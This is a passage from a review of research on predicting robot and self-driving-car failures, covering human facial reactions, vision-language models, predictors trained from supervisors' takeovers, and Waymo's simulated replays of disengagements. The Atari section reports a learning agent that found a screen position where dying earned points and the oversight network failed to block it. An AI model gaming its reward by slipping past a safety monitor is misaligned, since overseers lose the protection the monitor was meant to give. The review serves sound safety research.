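The ERR@HRI 3.0 challenge used the same recordings for a stricter test. The organisers, Parreira and colleagues, kept the unreactive viewers in the data. They used 23 people's recordings for training and those of the other six for testing, so the models were tested on people who weren't in the training data. Each team could submit predictions for the test set at most three times, which limited how much it could gain by trying many versions and keeping the one that scored best by chance.

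The test set had 180 clips; viewers had answered "poorly" for 77 and "well" for 103. The organisers scored each clip by the highest probability of "poorly" that a model gave at any point, because a brief wince may be more informative than an average over two seconds.

The study's own baseline was a standard image-recognition network retrained on the raw webcam pictures. Its AUROC of 0.564 could easily be due to chance. For a test of this size, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.65, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. The real uncertainty is greater because the approximation treats the 180 clips as independent, but they come from only six people. If about half of those six were unreactive, as in the full group, the result depends largely on the other three people's reactions.

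Nine teams signed up and three submitted valid models. Each of the three beat the organisers' baseline in at least one part of the challenge, which also included a task on reactions to failures. The organisers' paper omits the teams' scores and which baselines they beat, so perhaps none did better than 0.564 at reading forecasts.

Other work also suggests that models have more difficulty detecting errors from the reactions of people who weren't in their training data. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) gave people a neck-worn camera that films the face from below the chin. A model then reconstructed the whole face and used it to detect robot errors. It did better than models that used OpenFace or ordinary video, especially when its training data included the same person. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also found that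 models could recognise one person's reactions across different interactions, but didn't test them on new people.

### Reactions after the robot has failed

Most research on reading robot failures from observers' faces is about detecting failures rather than forecasting them. Detection should be easier, because the observer doesn't have to predict anything and a mug smashing on the floor should get a bigger reaction than one tilting on a tray.

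The BAD dataset has 2,452 recorded reactions to 46 videos: 40 show a robot or a human failing, and six show no failure. Each reaction is labeled by what the video showed rather than what the viewer thought, so a model's score measures how well it detects real failures from people's faces.

In the ERR@HRI 3.0 challenge, however, the baseline for this task mostly answered "failure" and had a balanced accuracy of just 50.4%. Only six of the videos had no failure in them, so the network had few examples of how people look when nothing goes wrong. The two baselines also used different networks. For both reasons, the difference in their scores doesn't show that reactions to failures are harder to read than forecasts.

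Other researchers have had more success. Parreira and colleagues report that Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) used people's facial movements to identify when a robot had failed, and that the same group later used them to detect different types of error. Stiber and Huang also found that reactions develop over time, for example from raised eyebrows into spoken comments.

Some people in Stiber's experiments reacted before the error, but only when it was easy to predict. These early reactions may therefore be most common when a robot with a decent failure predictor would least need help.

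A reaction that comes after the failure can still be useful, because the robot can then stop before it makes things worse or ask what it did wrong. But if the robot has already dropped a patient's medication into a sink, detecting the failure won't get the medication back, whereas a forecast could have prevented the drop.

It is also unclear how closely reactions to online videos resemble reactions to a robot in the same room. The viewers in *Bad Idea, Right?* were paid by the hour whether or not their forecasts were right, and nothing bad could happen to them. *RFM-HRI* (2026) used a setting closer to a real workplace, recording experts and non-experts as they retrieved items from a robotic crash cart, the trolley that holds a hospital's emergency supplies, while the researchers deliberately made the robot fail. The recordings include speech, facial movements, head position and gaze. The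 same paper describes an earlier project, EMPATHIC, that filmed people's faces while giving them incentives to care how well an agent did.

Such recordings should give a better idea of how people react when the outcome matters to them, but they mainly capture reactions to mistakes the agent is making or has already made. The two earlier ERR@HRI challenges also used recordings of people interacting with real robots or voice assistants, and neither included a task on behaviour before a failure. Most of the evidence that a model can tell from people's faces whether they expect a failure still comes from 29 people watching videos at home.

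### Letting a model watch the scene instead

A robot could also predict the outcome from its own cameras, without a bystander. This is fairly easy to try with a vision-language model, which takes in pictures or video together with text, because one can show it a clip and ask how it will end.

*Bad Idea or Good Prediction?* (Parreira, Quan and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with people. The models had to predict outcomes from video of the scene and from observers' facial reactions. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi, 2026) summarises the result, saying that the models performed strongly from the scene but made weaker use of the faces. It gives no figures, so it doesn't show whether the models beat people or how often either predicted the endings correctly. Robot Today's *Robots learn to anticipate chaos* probably describes the same study, and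 mentions a clip of a toddler carrying an overflowing mug of coffee.

It makes sense that the scene would be more useful than the face in this kind of test. The model receives everything the viewer saw, so the viewer's face can add only the part of their judgement that shows. In *Bad Idea, Right?*, Parreira and colleagues motivate their research with a different kind of case, in which someone walking quickly along a pavement in winter sees a bystander squinting and frowning at them. The bystander may know that the ground is icy, and the walker doesn't.

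A person's face would be most useful to a robot when the person knows something the robot's cameras don't show. One could test this by hiding part of the scene from the model but not from the viewer, then checking whether adding the viewer's face improves the model's forecasts. If it doesn't help even then, there is little reason to add face reading to a robot with good cameras.

Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues also compared people with models, but at predicting a person's next action rather than failure. They used 100 clips from a stationary robot that holds a tray. In 25 of them, the clip stopped about a second before the person of interest took something from the tray or placed something on it. The others stopped about a second before the person came closest to the robot without using the tray. Five people watched the clips and said whether the person would use the tray in the next two seconds.

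These five were right 87% of the time on average, while always answering "no" would have been right 75% of the time. The best vision-language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, got 79%, using a single picture of the person rather than the video. When models were given the full video with the person's position marked, as the human viewers were, they tended to answer "yes" too often. The largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, answered "yes" for 21 of the 25 people who used the tray, but also for about 42 of the 75 who didn't, so its precision was only 33%. Models often seemed to rely only on whether the person was approaching, and missed signs such as where the person was looking or whether their hands were full.

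The viewers' apparently clear advantage over the models may not carry over to robot failures. The models had no training examples for this task, whereas the viewers have watched other people all their lives and have much less experience of robot arms. Kandul and colleagues' students were also better at forecasting a human pilot than an AI one, so predicting what a person will do next may be close to the best case for human forecasters. The video test also had only five viewers, whose scores varied quite a lot.

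The models would also have been too slow to warn anyone in time during live use. They took between 2.5 and 17 seconds per clip, and the cutoff was only about a second before the event. Small networks that used only the person's body position took a few thousandths of a second, not counting the time needed to extract that position from the video, but they were less accurate than people who saw the same information.

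Some failures develop slowly enough that a vision-language model can still be useful. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) tests how well three of these models classify a moving robot's situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. It examines whether their warnings come early enough to act on and whether their stated confidence is well calibrated. It also describes FPC-VLA, a system for robot arms in which a vision-language model predicts failures and proposes corrections while the arm is working.

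## Robot supervisors whose interventions train a failure predictor

Unlike the people in these video experiments, who could only watch, someone supervising a robot arm can take the controls when it seems about to fail. Researchers can use these takeovers to train a failure predictor, labelling the moments just before each one as "failure" and the rest of the robot's own work as normal. They hope the predictor will learn to raise the alarm itself, so that nobody has to watch the robot all day.

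### An early version in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a model to imitate a person who stops an AI from causing disasters. The AI was learning Atari video games by trial and error. For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game, saw each move before it took effect and replaced any disastrous move with a safe one. A neural network then learned from these interventions which moves to block, and took over from the researcher.

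The researchers chose disasters that a person could easily see coming. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own barriers. The network prevented every disaster in both games. In Road Runner, where the character must not die on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier version of the Road Runner network did much worse. The AI could score extra points by dying at the right time, and after 16 million frames it found a way to do so in the top right corner of the screen, where the network didn't stop it. The researchers then looked through the overseer's 20,000 labelled frames and spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes. Retraining on the corrected labels cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The overseer had made these mistakes even though the game was slow and the definition of disaster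 was obvious.

Examples of disasters also take longer to collect as the agent improves. In Pong, the overseer took about 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a disaster, and the network needed 120 examples of disasters. That comes to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, only about one observation in 100,000 was a disaster. At that rate, Saunders and colleagues would need about 110 days to collect 120 examples.

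Takeovers have also served as labels for physical robots. *LaND* (2020) describes a wheeled robot that learned to drive on pavements from the moments when its human monitor switched off its autonomy. The monitor did this when the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, so many of these labels are closer to detecting a failure than predicting one.

### From takeovers to alarms

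Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, tried to predict a robot arm's failures. They extended Sirius, a system in which a robot learns from a supervisor's corrections, which Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Robot Learning on the Job*. They meant the extended system to call the supervisor only when the robot needs help.

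The robot arm first learns a task by copying human demonstrations. In the first round of real work, a person watches the whole time and takes over whenever they choose. The researchers label the states right before each takeover as failures, then use the recordings to train the parts of the predictor.

One part is a model that predicts how the scene will change. A neural network compresses the camera images and the arm's position into a list of numbers, and the model predicts the next list from the recent ones and the arm's next action. The prediction is partly random, so the model can produce many different futures from the same starting point. The arm's controller works from the same lists, so the software can run the two in a loop where the controller picks an action, the model predicts the result, and the controller uses that result to pick its next action.

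Another part is a classifier that sorts states into failure, normal operation and intervention. The intervention class covers the time when the person is in control. It would be misleading to label these states as normal, because the arm is often in much the same position as just before the takeover, or as failures, because the person is fixing the problem. Liu and colleagues report that a separate class made the classifier more accurate.

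While the robot works, the software simulates 200 futures, each 10 steps long, and puts them through two checks:

- **Unfamiliar states.** The software measures how far the predicted states are from the closest states in the human demonstrations. If the average distance is too large, it calls for help.
- **Likely failures.** If the states look familiar, the classifier estimates the chance of failure in each future. When the average is above 0.6, the software flags the current state, and it calls for help once it has flagged 5 of the last 10 states.

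Waiting for five flags prevents a single odd prediction from triggering a call to the supervisor, but it shortens the warning. If the first flag comes 10 steps before the trouble and the other four come on the next four steps, the alarm comes six steps before the trouble.

The two checks seem to catch different problems. In both simulated tasks, the robot and its supervisor succeeded more often with both checks than with either one alone. The first check can detect that the arm is in an unusual position, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, while the classifier can detect small errors at a critical point, such as a slightly misaligned part.

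When the alarm sounds, the person starts watching and decides whether to take over. Any new takeovers become training data for the next round. The predictor could keep missing some kinds of failure, because after the first round the person watches only when the alarm sounds. If the predictor misses a failure, the person doesn't take over, so there is no "failure" label to learn from.

### Comparing the alarms with a supervisor's takeovers

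To test the alarms, Liu and colleagues had a person watch the robot constantly and take over whenever it seemed unsafe. They then ran the predictor on the recordings and measured how well its alarms matched the person's takeovers.

Their main measure is intersection over union, the number of time steps that both the person and the predictor flagged, divided by the number that at least one of them flagged. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they never flag the same step. An invented run of 100 steps shows what an overlap of 0.3 looks like:

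| | Steps | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor flagged | 41–52 | 12 |
| Predictor flagged | 47–60 | 14 |
| Both flagged | 47–52 | 6 |
| At least one flagged | 41–60 | 20 |

The overlap is 6/20, or 0.3. The predictor flagged half of the steps the supervisor flagged, and more than half of its own flags fell outside the supervisor's range. It also started six steps late. If it had flagged steps 33–46 instead, it would have started eight steps early, and the overlap would still have been 0.3. The overlap doesn't account for lead time, which is the main reason to want a forecast.

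The other measure is the distance to the closest intervention. The researchers counted the steps from each takeover to the nearest alarm and from each alarm to the nearest takeover, then averaged these distances. With one takeover at step 60 and one alarm at step 45, the distance is 15. An alarm at step 75 would give the same result, so this measure also doesn't score early warnings better than late ones.

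Liu and colleagues compared their predictor with three earlier methods:

| Task | Overlap, their method | Overlap, rival methods | Distance in steps, their method | Distance in steps, rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 0.279 | 0.074–0.153 | 89.1 | 94.7–172.7 |
| Threading (simulated) | 0.317 | 0.044–0.078 | 30.1 | 47.1–129.8 |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 0.205 | 0.089–0.103 | 37.7 | 47.9–83.6 |
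| Gear assembly (real) | 0.255 | 0.120–0.197 | 23.5 | 27.9–52.7 |

Their method did best on every task by both measures, but its agreement with the supervisor was still fairly low. The average distances are also much longer than the 10 steps that the software simulates, perhaps partly because a few alarms were far from any takeover.

An overlap of 0.2 to 0.3 is hard to judge without two other numbers. The first is the score of a predictor that flags every step, which equals the share of steps that the supervisor flagged. That share is 0.12 in the invented run, but it would be 0.3 if the supervisor had flagged 30 of the 100 steps. Liu and colleagues don't give the share for their test. The second number is the overlap between two human supervisors watching the same run. If that were only 0.35, the predictor would be close to the best anyone could expect. The researchers couldn't measure this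 overlap because only one person supervised each task.

The comparison also favours Liu and colleagues' method because it is the only one trained to imitate a supervisor, and the takeovers in its training and test data presumably came from the same person. Its agreement with a different supervisor might be lower. Two of the rivals, ThriftyDAgger and PATO, train several controllers and measure how much they disagree. This causes false alarms when there is more than one good way to proceed, for example when the arm is about to grasp or release something. The third, MoMaRT, flags camera images that a neural network reconstructs poorly. It often misses failures because a part that lands just outside its hole looks almost the same as one that fits.

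### Did the robot finish the task?

Task success is a better test in one respect, because it can be checked without relying on the supervisor's opinion. Liu and colleagues measured how often the robot and its supervisor completed the task together, while keeping the number of interventions similar across methods. By the third round, their system succeeded in 100% of nut assembly runs and 98.7% of threading runs, compared with 88.1% and 80.0% for the best rival on each task. On the real robot, it packed coffee pods successfully 92.5% of the time and assembled gears 82.9% of the time. ThriftyDAgger, the only rival they tested there, had success rates of 57.5% and 70.0%.

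Better forecasts may not explain all of these large differences. The arm's controller was also retrained on the human corrections in each round, so a method that called for help at more instructive moments could end up with a better controller. The new system also had a person watching throughout its first round.

A slightly late alarm also does less harm in these tasks than it would with a robot that can drop something fragile, because the arm moved slowly and a person could usually undo its mistakes by remote control.

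### Outcomes that nobody observes

A takeover hides whether the robot would have failed, so it can be almost impossible to tell how accurate a supervisor's forecasts are. Suppose a supervisor watches 100 runs, takes over in 40, and sees 2 of the other 60 fail. Without help, the robot might have failed in only those 2 runs or in as many as 42. The supervisor's precision, the share of takeovers in which the robot would have failed, could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%. A predictor that reproduced all 40 takeovers would agree closely with the supervisor, but we still wouldn't know whether it could predict failures.

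*Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) discusses the same problem in medicine, where scores that estimate how ill a patient is are trained on the complications that follow. Treatment prevents some complications, so the scores partly reflect which patients doctors tend to treat, and may stop working when treatment habits change. For a robot, the equivalent change would be a new supervisor who is quicker or slower to step in.

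When a system asks a person to predict failure, some of the answers can be checked. The predictor in *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) stops a simulated robot arm when it predicts a failure and asks the person whether the arm will fail. If the person says no, the arm carries on, and the outcome shows whether they were right. If the person says yes, they take over, so no one learns whether the arm would have failed. The system accepts either answer as correct, however, and adjusts its sensitivity, lowering it a little after each false alarm and raising it by three times as much after a failure that the predictor missed and the person had to catch.

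Ablett and colleagues tested their predictor separately on 200 runs at each of several stages of training, and let every run continue to success or failure. The predictor did better than chance in most cases but didn't consistently improve with more data. They didn't use such runs to test the person's forecasts, although this would be fairly easy in a simulator, which can pause a run for a forecast and then continue it regardless of the answer.

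*RESCUE* (2026) tests automatic alarms in a related way, by restoring saved states of the robot and its controller to measure whether stepping in would have helped. This is much harder with a real robot arm, since someone would have to put every object back exactly where it was.

### Other reasons to take over

Even if researchers could observe every outcome, a takeover would be an imperfect failure forecast, because people also consider what a failure would cost and how much work it is to step in. *MILE* expresses this as a formula. Let $Q_h$ be the value of the action that the person would take, $Q_r$ the value of what they expect the robot to do, and $c$ the effort of intervening. The probability of a takeover is then

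$$\Phi(Q_h - Q_r - c),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

Suppose a robot arm is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. The supervisor is more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, even if the robot is equally likely to hit it. A predictor that learns from these takeovers would give the glass jar a higher "failure" score, so the score isn't a probability of failure. That may be fine for deciding when to call someone, since the glass jar deserves more attention. But the score would also change if the supervisor got a more awkward joystick, even if the robot behaved exactly as before.

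People also step in because the robot is getting nowhere. In the experiment that *Q-OIL* describes, the robot's next action was about as good, on average, when people took over as at other times, but before takeovers its progress had stalled or reversed over several steps. Labels that cover only the last moments before a takeover may therefore miss trouble that started much earlier. A stalled robot may also just be slow, and someone training it has good reason to interrupt when it wastes time, even if they think it would eventually succeed.

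Some corrections may just reflect a different way of doing the task. *Q-OIL* found that people's corrections often differed from what the robot eventually learned to do, even though both usually worked. For example, a person may steer the arm to grasp an object from the left while the robot is learning to grasp it from the right.

These findings make it risky to score a predictor by its agreement with people. If the predictor flags a real failure that the supervisor missed, that counts as a false alarm, while predicting a failure where the supervisor took over unnecessarily counts as correct. A predictor can therefore never appear better than its supervisor. That standard could be low, since Kandul and colleagues' students were right about only 59% of the AI's landings when they knew it was flying. Experienced robot supervisors are probably better judges than novices at a video game, but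 Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often their supervisors were right.

A reasonable reply to this objection is that, in deployment, the alarm is meant to fetch a person, who then decides what to do. An alarm wastes that person's time if they see no reason to step in, so it is worth measuring how well alarms agree with their judgement. Learning from takeovers also avoids letting a robot break things just to collect examples of failure, whereas ThriftyDAgger needs extra runs that may fail. Some failures are also partly a matter of judgement. If the supervisor thinks the arm is handling a part too roughly, there may be no better standard than the supervisor's opinion.

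This seems a good reason to train on takeovers, especially for a new robot with few recorded failures, but it's a less convincing reason to test the predictor by its agreement with supervisors. If a supervisor tends to overlook one kind of failure, the predictor will learn to miss it too and won't call the supervisor when it happens. Researchers could look for these missed failures by letting a random sample of simulated runs continue without intervention.

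### Alarms without human labels

FAIL-Detect avoids takeover labels by learning only from successful runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who present it in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, argue that there are too many ways for a robot to fail for anyone to collect examples of them all. (They also list Liu and colleagues' method among those that need failed runs, although takeovers are enough for it.)

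FAIL-Detect scores each moment of a run by how unusual it looks compared with successful runs, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that changes over the course of the run. The researchers set this threshold using another set of successful runs, which lets them limit the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm. This limit is guaranteed only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

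Xu and colleagues tested nine kinds of score against the actual outcomes. With the best score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Someone who had to choose one score in advance would probably do a little worse.

The method had more trouble in unfamiliar conditions. When a robot had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones, or fold a towel that started out crumpled, thresholds from familiar runs often led to alarms in nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. They may be right, but that depends on what people would find acceptable, which success data doesn't show.

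They use examples to check whether the alarms match human intuition, but don't ask people. In one example, the alarm sounds when a square slips out of the gripper, and in another, when two arms drop a hammer while passing it between them. These alarms make sense to anyone watching, but they detect failures rather than forecast them. A proper test would have several people mark when they began to expect a failure, then compare those times with the alarms and the outcomes.

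*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) goes back to using real failures. It trains a detector on successful and failed runs, and adds a model that predicts what the robot's next actions will lead to. This lets the monitor estimate the risk of an action before the robot carries it out.

### A model that decides when to step in

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a model most of the supervisor's job, including the decision to intervene. The work uses real robot arms that learn by trial and error and normally need a person to step in whenever they get stuck.

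A separate model estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned this from successful runs, in which the target value rises steadily to 1, and failed runs, in which it stays at 0. If $V_t$ is the estimate at step $t$ and $\Delta V_t$ its latest change, the risk is

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i\,(0.005-\Delta V_{t-i}).$$

The sum compares progress over the last eight steps with an expected gain of 0.005 per step, and gives recent steps more weight. Suppose the robot's estimated progress is 0.4. If the estimate has been flat for eight steps, the risk is about 0.017, and if it has been rising by 0.01 per step, the risk is about −0.017. The model steps in when the risk is above zero, so it would do so only in the first case. It then searches a memory of past runs for a similar situation that led to good progress, and steers the arm towards the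 state that followed.

The people in the *Q-OIL* experiment tended to step in when progress stalled, but UniIntervene doesn't learn this from their takeovers. Deng and colleagues created its training labels with rules that search the estimated values for declines, plateaus and sudden drops. This avoids treating every decision a supervisor makes as correct, but it makes the labels depend on the value estimates. If those estimates are poor, the model will step in too early or too late.

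Matching the labels well doesn't guarantee useful interventions. In a test on two tasks, Deng and colleagues removed the memory that tells the robot where to recover to. The model matched the intervention labels exactly as well as before, but the robot's success rate fell from 95% to 85%. It makes sense that knowing when to intervene isn't much help if the robot doesn't know what to do next, but the evidence is weak because the difference is only about four runs in 40.

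Across five tasks, UniIntervene had an average success rate of 88%, compared with 81% for a standard method in which a person makes all the corrections. It also reduced the share of training steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. The improvement in success may be partly luck, since there were only 20 test runs per task. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) later compared the same two methods on a slightly different set of tasks, with 60 test runs each, and both succeeded 83.67% of the time. UniIntervene still reduced the share of human-controlled steps, from 54.0% to 18.8%.

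The newer system, UniIntervene++, also deals with part of the censoring problem. If a model always steps in early, there is no data on whether the robot still needs help, so the system regularly schedules periods when the robot has to work without automated assistance. These periods get longer if the robot keeps making progress along the path of a successful demonstration. They show what the robot can do by itself for a limited time, but not whether it would have failed in the runs where a person took over for safety.

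Lin and colleagues report an average success rate of 89.67%. People controlled the robot for just 0.77% of training steps, while people and automated assistance together controlled it for 56%. People mostly took over early in training, when the robot got into unsafe positions.

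## Forecasting trouble on the road

Researchers can check a supervisor's prediction about a simulated robot arm by letting the arm continue and possibly fail. They can't do that with a car in traffic, so they have shown people recordings of real accidents and simulated what automated cars would have done if their safety drivers hadn't taken over.

### Watching traffic clips

In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) tested how early people can tell that an accident is coming. They cut five overlapping two-second clips from each of 100 traffic videos, half of which led to a collision. Thirty licensed drivers watched all 500 clips in random order and said after each one whether an accident would happen within the next few seconds. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. Ryu and Wallraven named the resulting dataset Attention-DADA. They also gave the same task to five vision-language models.

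They scored the answers with macro F1, which averages the F1 score for "accident" answers with the F1 score for "no accident" answers. An F1 score combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. Because half the clips led to an accident, tossing a coin would score about 0.5 and always giving the same answer would score 0.33.

| Time from end of clip to collision (or end of video) | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Three open models |
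|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 seconds | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.38–0.46 |
| 3.5 seconds | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.38–0.47 |
| 2.5 seconds | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.38–0.48 |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.41–0.53 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.42–0.56 |

People scored slightly below chance on the earliest clips. They probably answered "no accident" most of the time because the traffic still looked normal. Most of their later improvement came from the accident videos. They also agreed with each other much more as the collision approached.

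The two commercial models did a little better than people on the earliest clips but barely improved until the last one, where they were 0.26 behind people. Telling the models what to pay attention to, such as vehicles, raised the best score on the last clip to 0.67. It helped less to highlight the parts of the picture that people had looked at. Ryu and Wallraven chose fast commercial models from 2025, so these results don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

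People forecast best half a second ahead, which is too late to be much use. Most drivers need longer than that to react, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in that time. People scored 0.73 a second and a half ahead, and did little better than chance at two and a half seconds. They might have done better if they had watched each scene develop, as a driver does, instead of seeing two seconds of it. But each video appeared five times, so someone who had already seen the last clip could have recognised an earlier one, which could have raised the scores.

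The human advantage just before an accident may also depend on the situation. In *Seeing What Matters*, Ryu, Ju and Wallraven (2025) had 71 people drive towards a fork in virtual reality. One road led off a cliff, and trees suddenly blocked the other. Thirty observers then watched short clips and predicted which way each driver would go. The observers did better than the AI models overall, but not in the final moments before the event.

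Both experiments test how well people predict traffic or human drivers, but neither tests whether they can predict an automated driver's faults. Someone who sees a cyclist wobbling towards the road may correctly expect trouble, but to predict an automated car's failure they also need to know whether the car has detected the cyclist and what it will do next. The students who watched the lunar landings found an AI pilot harder to predict than a human one, and the viewers of the robot clips never got to know any one system.

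### Replaying a takeover

Safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel of an automated car during testing, get to know one system. They watch the road and take over when they think they need to. The industry calls a takeover a disengagement, although the term also covers cases where the automated system switches itself off. As with robot arms, a takeover prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done on its own.

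Waymo, which runs robotaxis, estimates the missing outcome by simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the steps:

1. The simulator starts with the car's position and motion just before the takeover. It runs the driving software that the car was using that day on the recorded sensor data, and calculates how the car would have moved over the next few seconds.
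2. It checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, a model of human behaviour replaces that road user's recorded movements. The model allows for a reaction time and then makes the person brake or swerve, within the limits of what people can do.
4. If the two still touch, Waymo counts a simulated contact and estimates how severe it would have been.

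The third step is needed because other people respond to what the car does. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing, so the recorded path of the vehicle behind runs through it. A real driver would probably have braked, and the behaviour model allows for that.

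Schwall and colleagues applied this method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with safety drivers. They also included 65,000 miles driven with no one at the wheel in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. They counted every contact, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Vehicles turning or crossing paths | 1 | 14 |
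| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hits stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

From the actual contacts alone, the main danger would seem to be getting hit from behind. The simulations add 14 collisions between vehicles turning or crossing paths, which tend to be more serious than rear-end collisions. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle were simulated.

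These figures also roughly indicate how many collisions the safety drivers prevented. If nobody had intervened, the car would have been in 46 contacts, excluding one that happened without a safety driver. Takeovers prevented 27 of these (59%) and made two others less severe. Most of the rest were rear-end collisions, many of them while the car was standing still, and a safety driver can do little to prevent those.

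By contrast, almost none of the takeovers prevented a collision. Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact after more than 99.9% of them. Since 29 takeovers led to a simulated contact, there must have been at least 29,000 takeovers, or about one every 210 miles. Treating each one as a forecast of a collision would give a precision below 0.1%, but would be unfair to the safety drivers, because only a tiny fraction of takeovers had anything to do with safety. To judge their forecasts, we would need to know how many times they took over because they expected a collision.

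The safety drivers' record may not carry over to ordinary car owners either. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them, banned them from using phones and monitored them for drowsiness.

### What the simulation assumes about other people

The behaviour model gives one fixed response to each situation, although real people's responses vary. At 30 mph, a driver who reacts half a second later than the model assumes travels almost seven metres further before braking, which can turn a near miss into a collision. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated contacts might not have happened in reality, and that some takeovers with no simulated contact might have ended in a collision if the other driver had been distracted. They suggest estimating a probability of contact instead, to account for a range of reactions.

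Sometimes the analysts also have to judge what condition the other driver was in. The one head-on collision involved a driver going the wrong way late at night. In the simulation, Waymo's car stops in its lane and the other vehicle hits it at 29 mph. Waymo thought the driver was probably impaired or very tired, so it assumed they would not have tried to avoid the car, though an alert driver might have swerved.

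The method may also miss some collisions, because it models other people's reactions only when the simulated car overlaps with someone's recorded position. Suppose the car would have hesitated at a junction, but the safety driver took over and kept going. A driver on the side road waited for them to pass, but might have pulled out in front of a hesitating car. The recording shows this driver waiting, so there is no overlap and the method doesn't model how the driver might have reacted.

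Waymo can test some of its assumptions. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests to confirm, for example, that the real car brakes as hard as the simulated one. It is much harder to test how another road user would have reacted to something the car never did. This matters a lot here because nearly all of the 47 contacts involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else.

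Despite these problems, replaying a takeover in simulation is much better than treating it as proof of a failure. Everything up to the takeover really happened, and the simulation has to fill in only the few seconds after it. Replaying is less useful for faults that take longer to cause trouble, or for failures that don't involve contact, such as frightening a cyclist.

### Learning to predict the car's failures

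A learned failure predictor could warn the safety driver, but its developers first have to decide what counts as a failure. An early example, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018), counted any large departure from human driving as a failure.

The driving model processed recordings of people driving in Switzerland and calculated the steering angle and speed it would have chosen at each moment, but never controlled a car. It failed if its choice differed from the person's by more than a set limit, which ranged from 5 degrees or 2 km/h under the strictest definition to 10 degrees or 5 km/h under the loosest. A second network learned to use the camera images, speed and steering to predict whether the model would fail at any point in the next two seconds.

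Hecker and colleagues then compared two hypothetical ways of handing control to a human driver: at the moments predicted to be riskiest, or at regular intervals. With the person driving 25% of the time, they report that using the predictions gave a "safety gain" of 154% under the loosest definition of failure but only 19% under the strictest. If the gain compares how many failures remain, regular handovers would leave 75% of them, while handovers based on the predictions would leave about 30% under the loosest definition and 63% under the strictest. The researchers suspect that random noise in people's steering and speed affected the results more under the strictest definition.

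Not all of these failures were dangerous. The model did badly at junctions partly because its inputs didn't include where the driver was going. If it steered left and the person turned right, that counted as a failure even if both roads were clear. This definition of failure would also miss any mistake that the person and the model both made.

In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) used takeovers instead. They trained a network on recordings from BMW research cars, using up to ten seconds of data before each takeover. The network received only the number of objects the car had detected and basic measurements such as the car's speed and steering angle. It predicted takeovers up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy. A later paper from the same project, *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*,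 used the cars' planned paths and drew on more than 2,600 takeovers.

Kuhn's thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), compared different kinds of data for predicting takeovers. Average accuracy was 78.8% with the car's state, 79.6% with its planned paths, 85.1% with camera images and 89.1% with all three. The combined predictor caught over 86% of the takeovers seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate below 15%.

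Seven seconds is much more useful than two, but a 15% false alarm rate would mean a lot of them on an ordinary drive. An hour contains 360 ten-second stretches. If the predictor ran once in each and gave a false alarm in 15% of them, it would interrupt the driver about 54 times an hour. With one real takeover an hour, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

Even a correct alarm predicts only a takeover. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, another paper from the project, notes that either a person or an automatic safety system can trigger one. Waymo's simulations suggest that very few takeovers prevent a collision, although BMW's test cars and drivers may have been quite different. So the predictor could be good at predicting when a safety driver will get nervous without being good at predicting accidents.

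### Newer predictors

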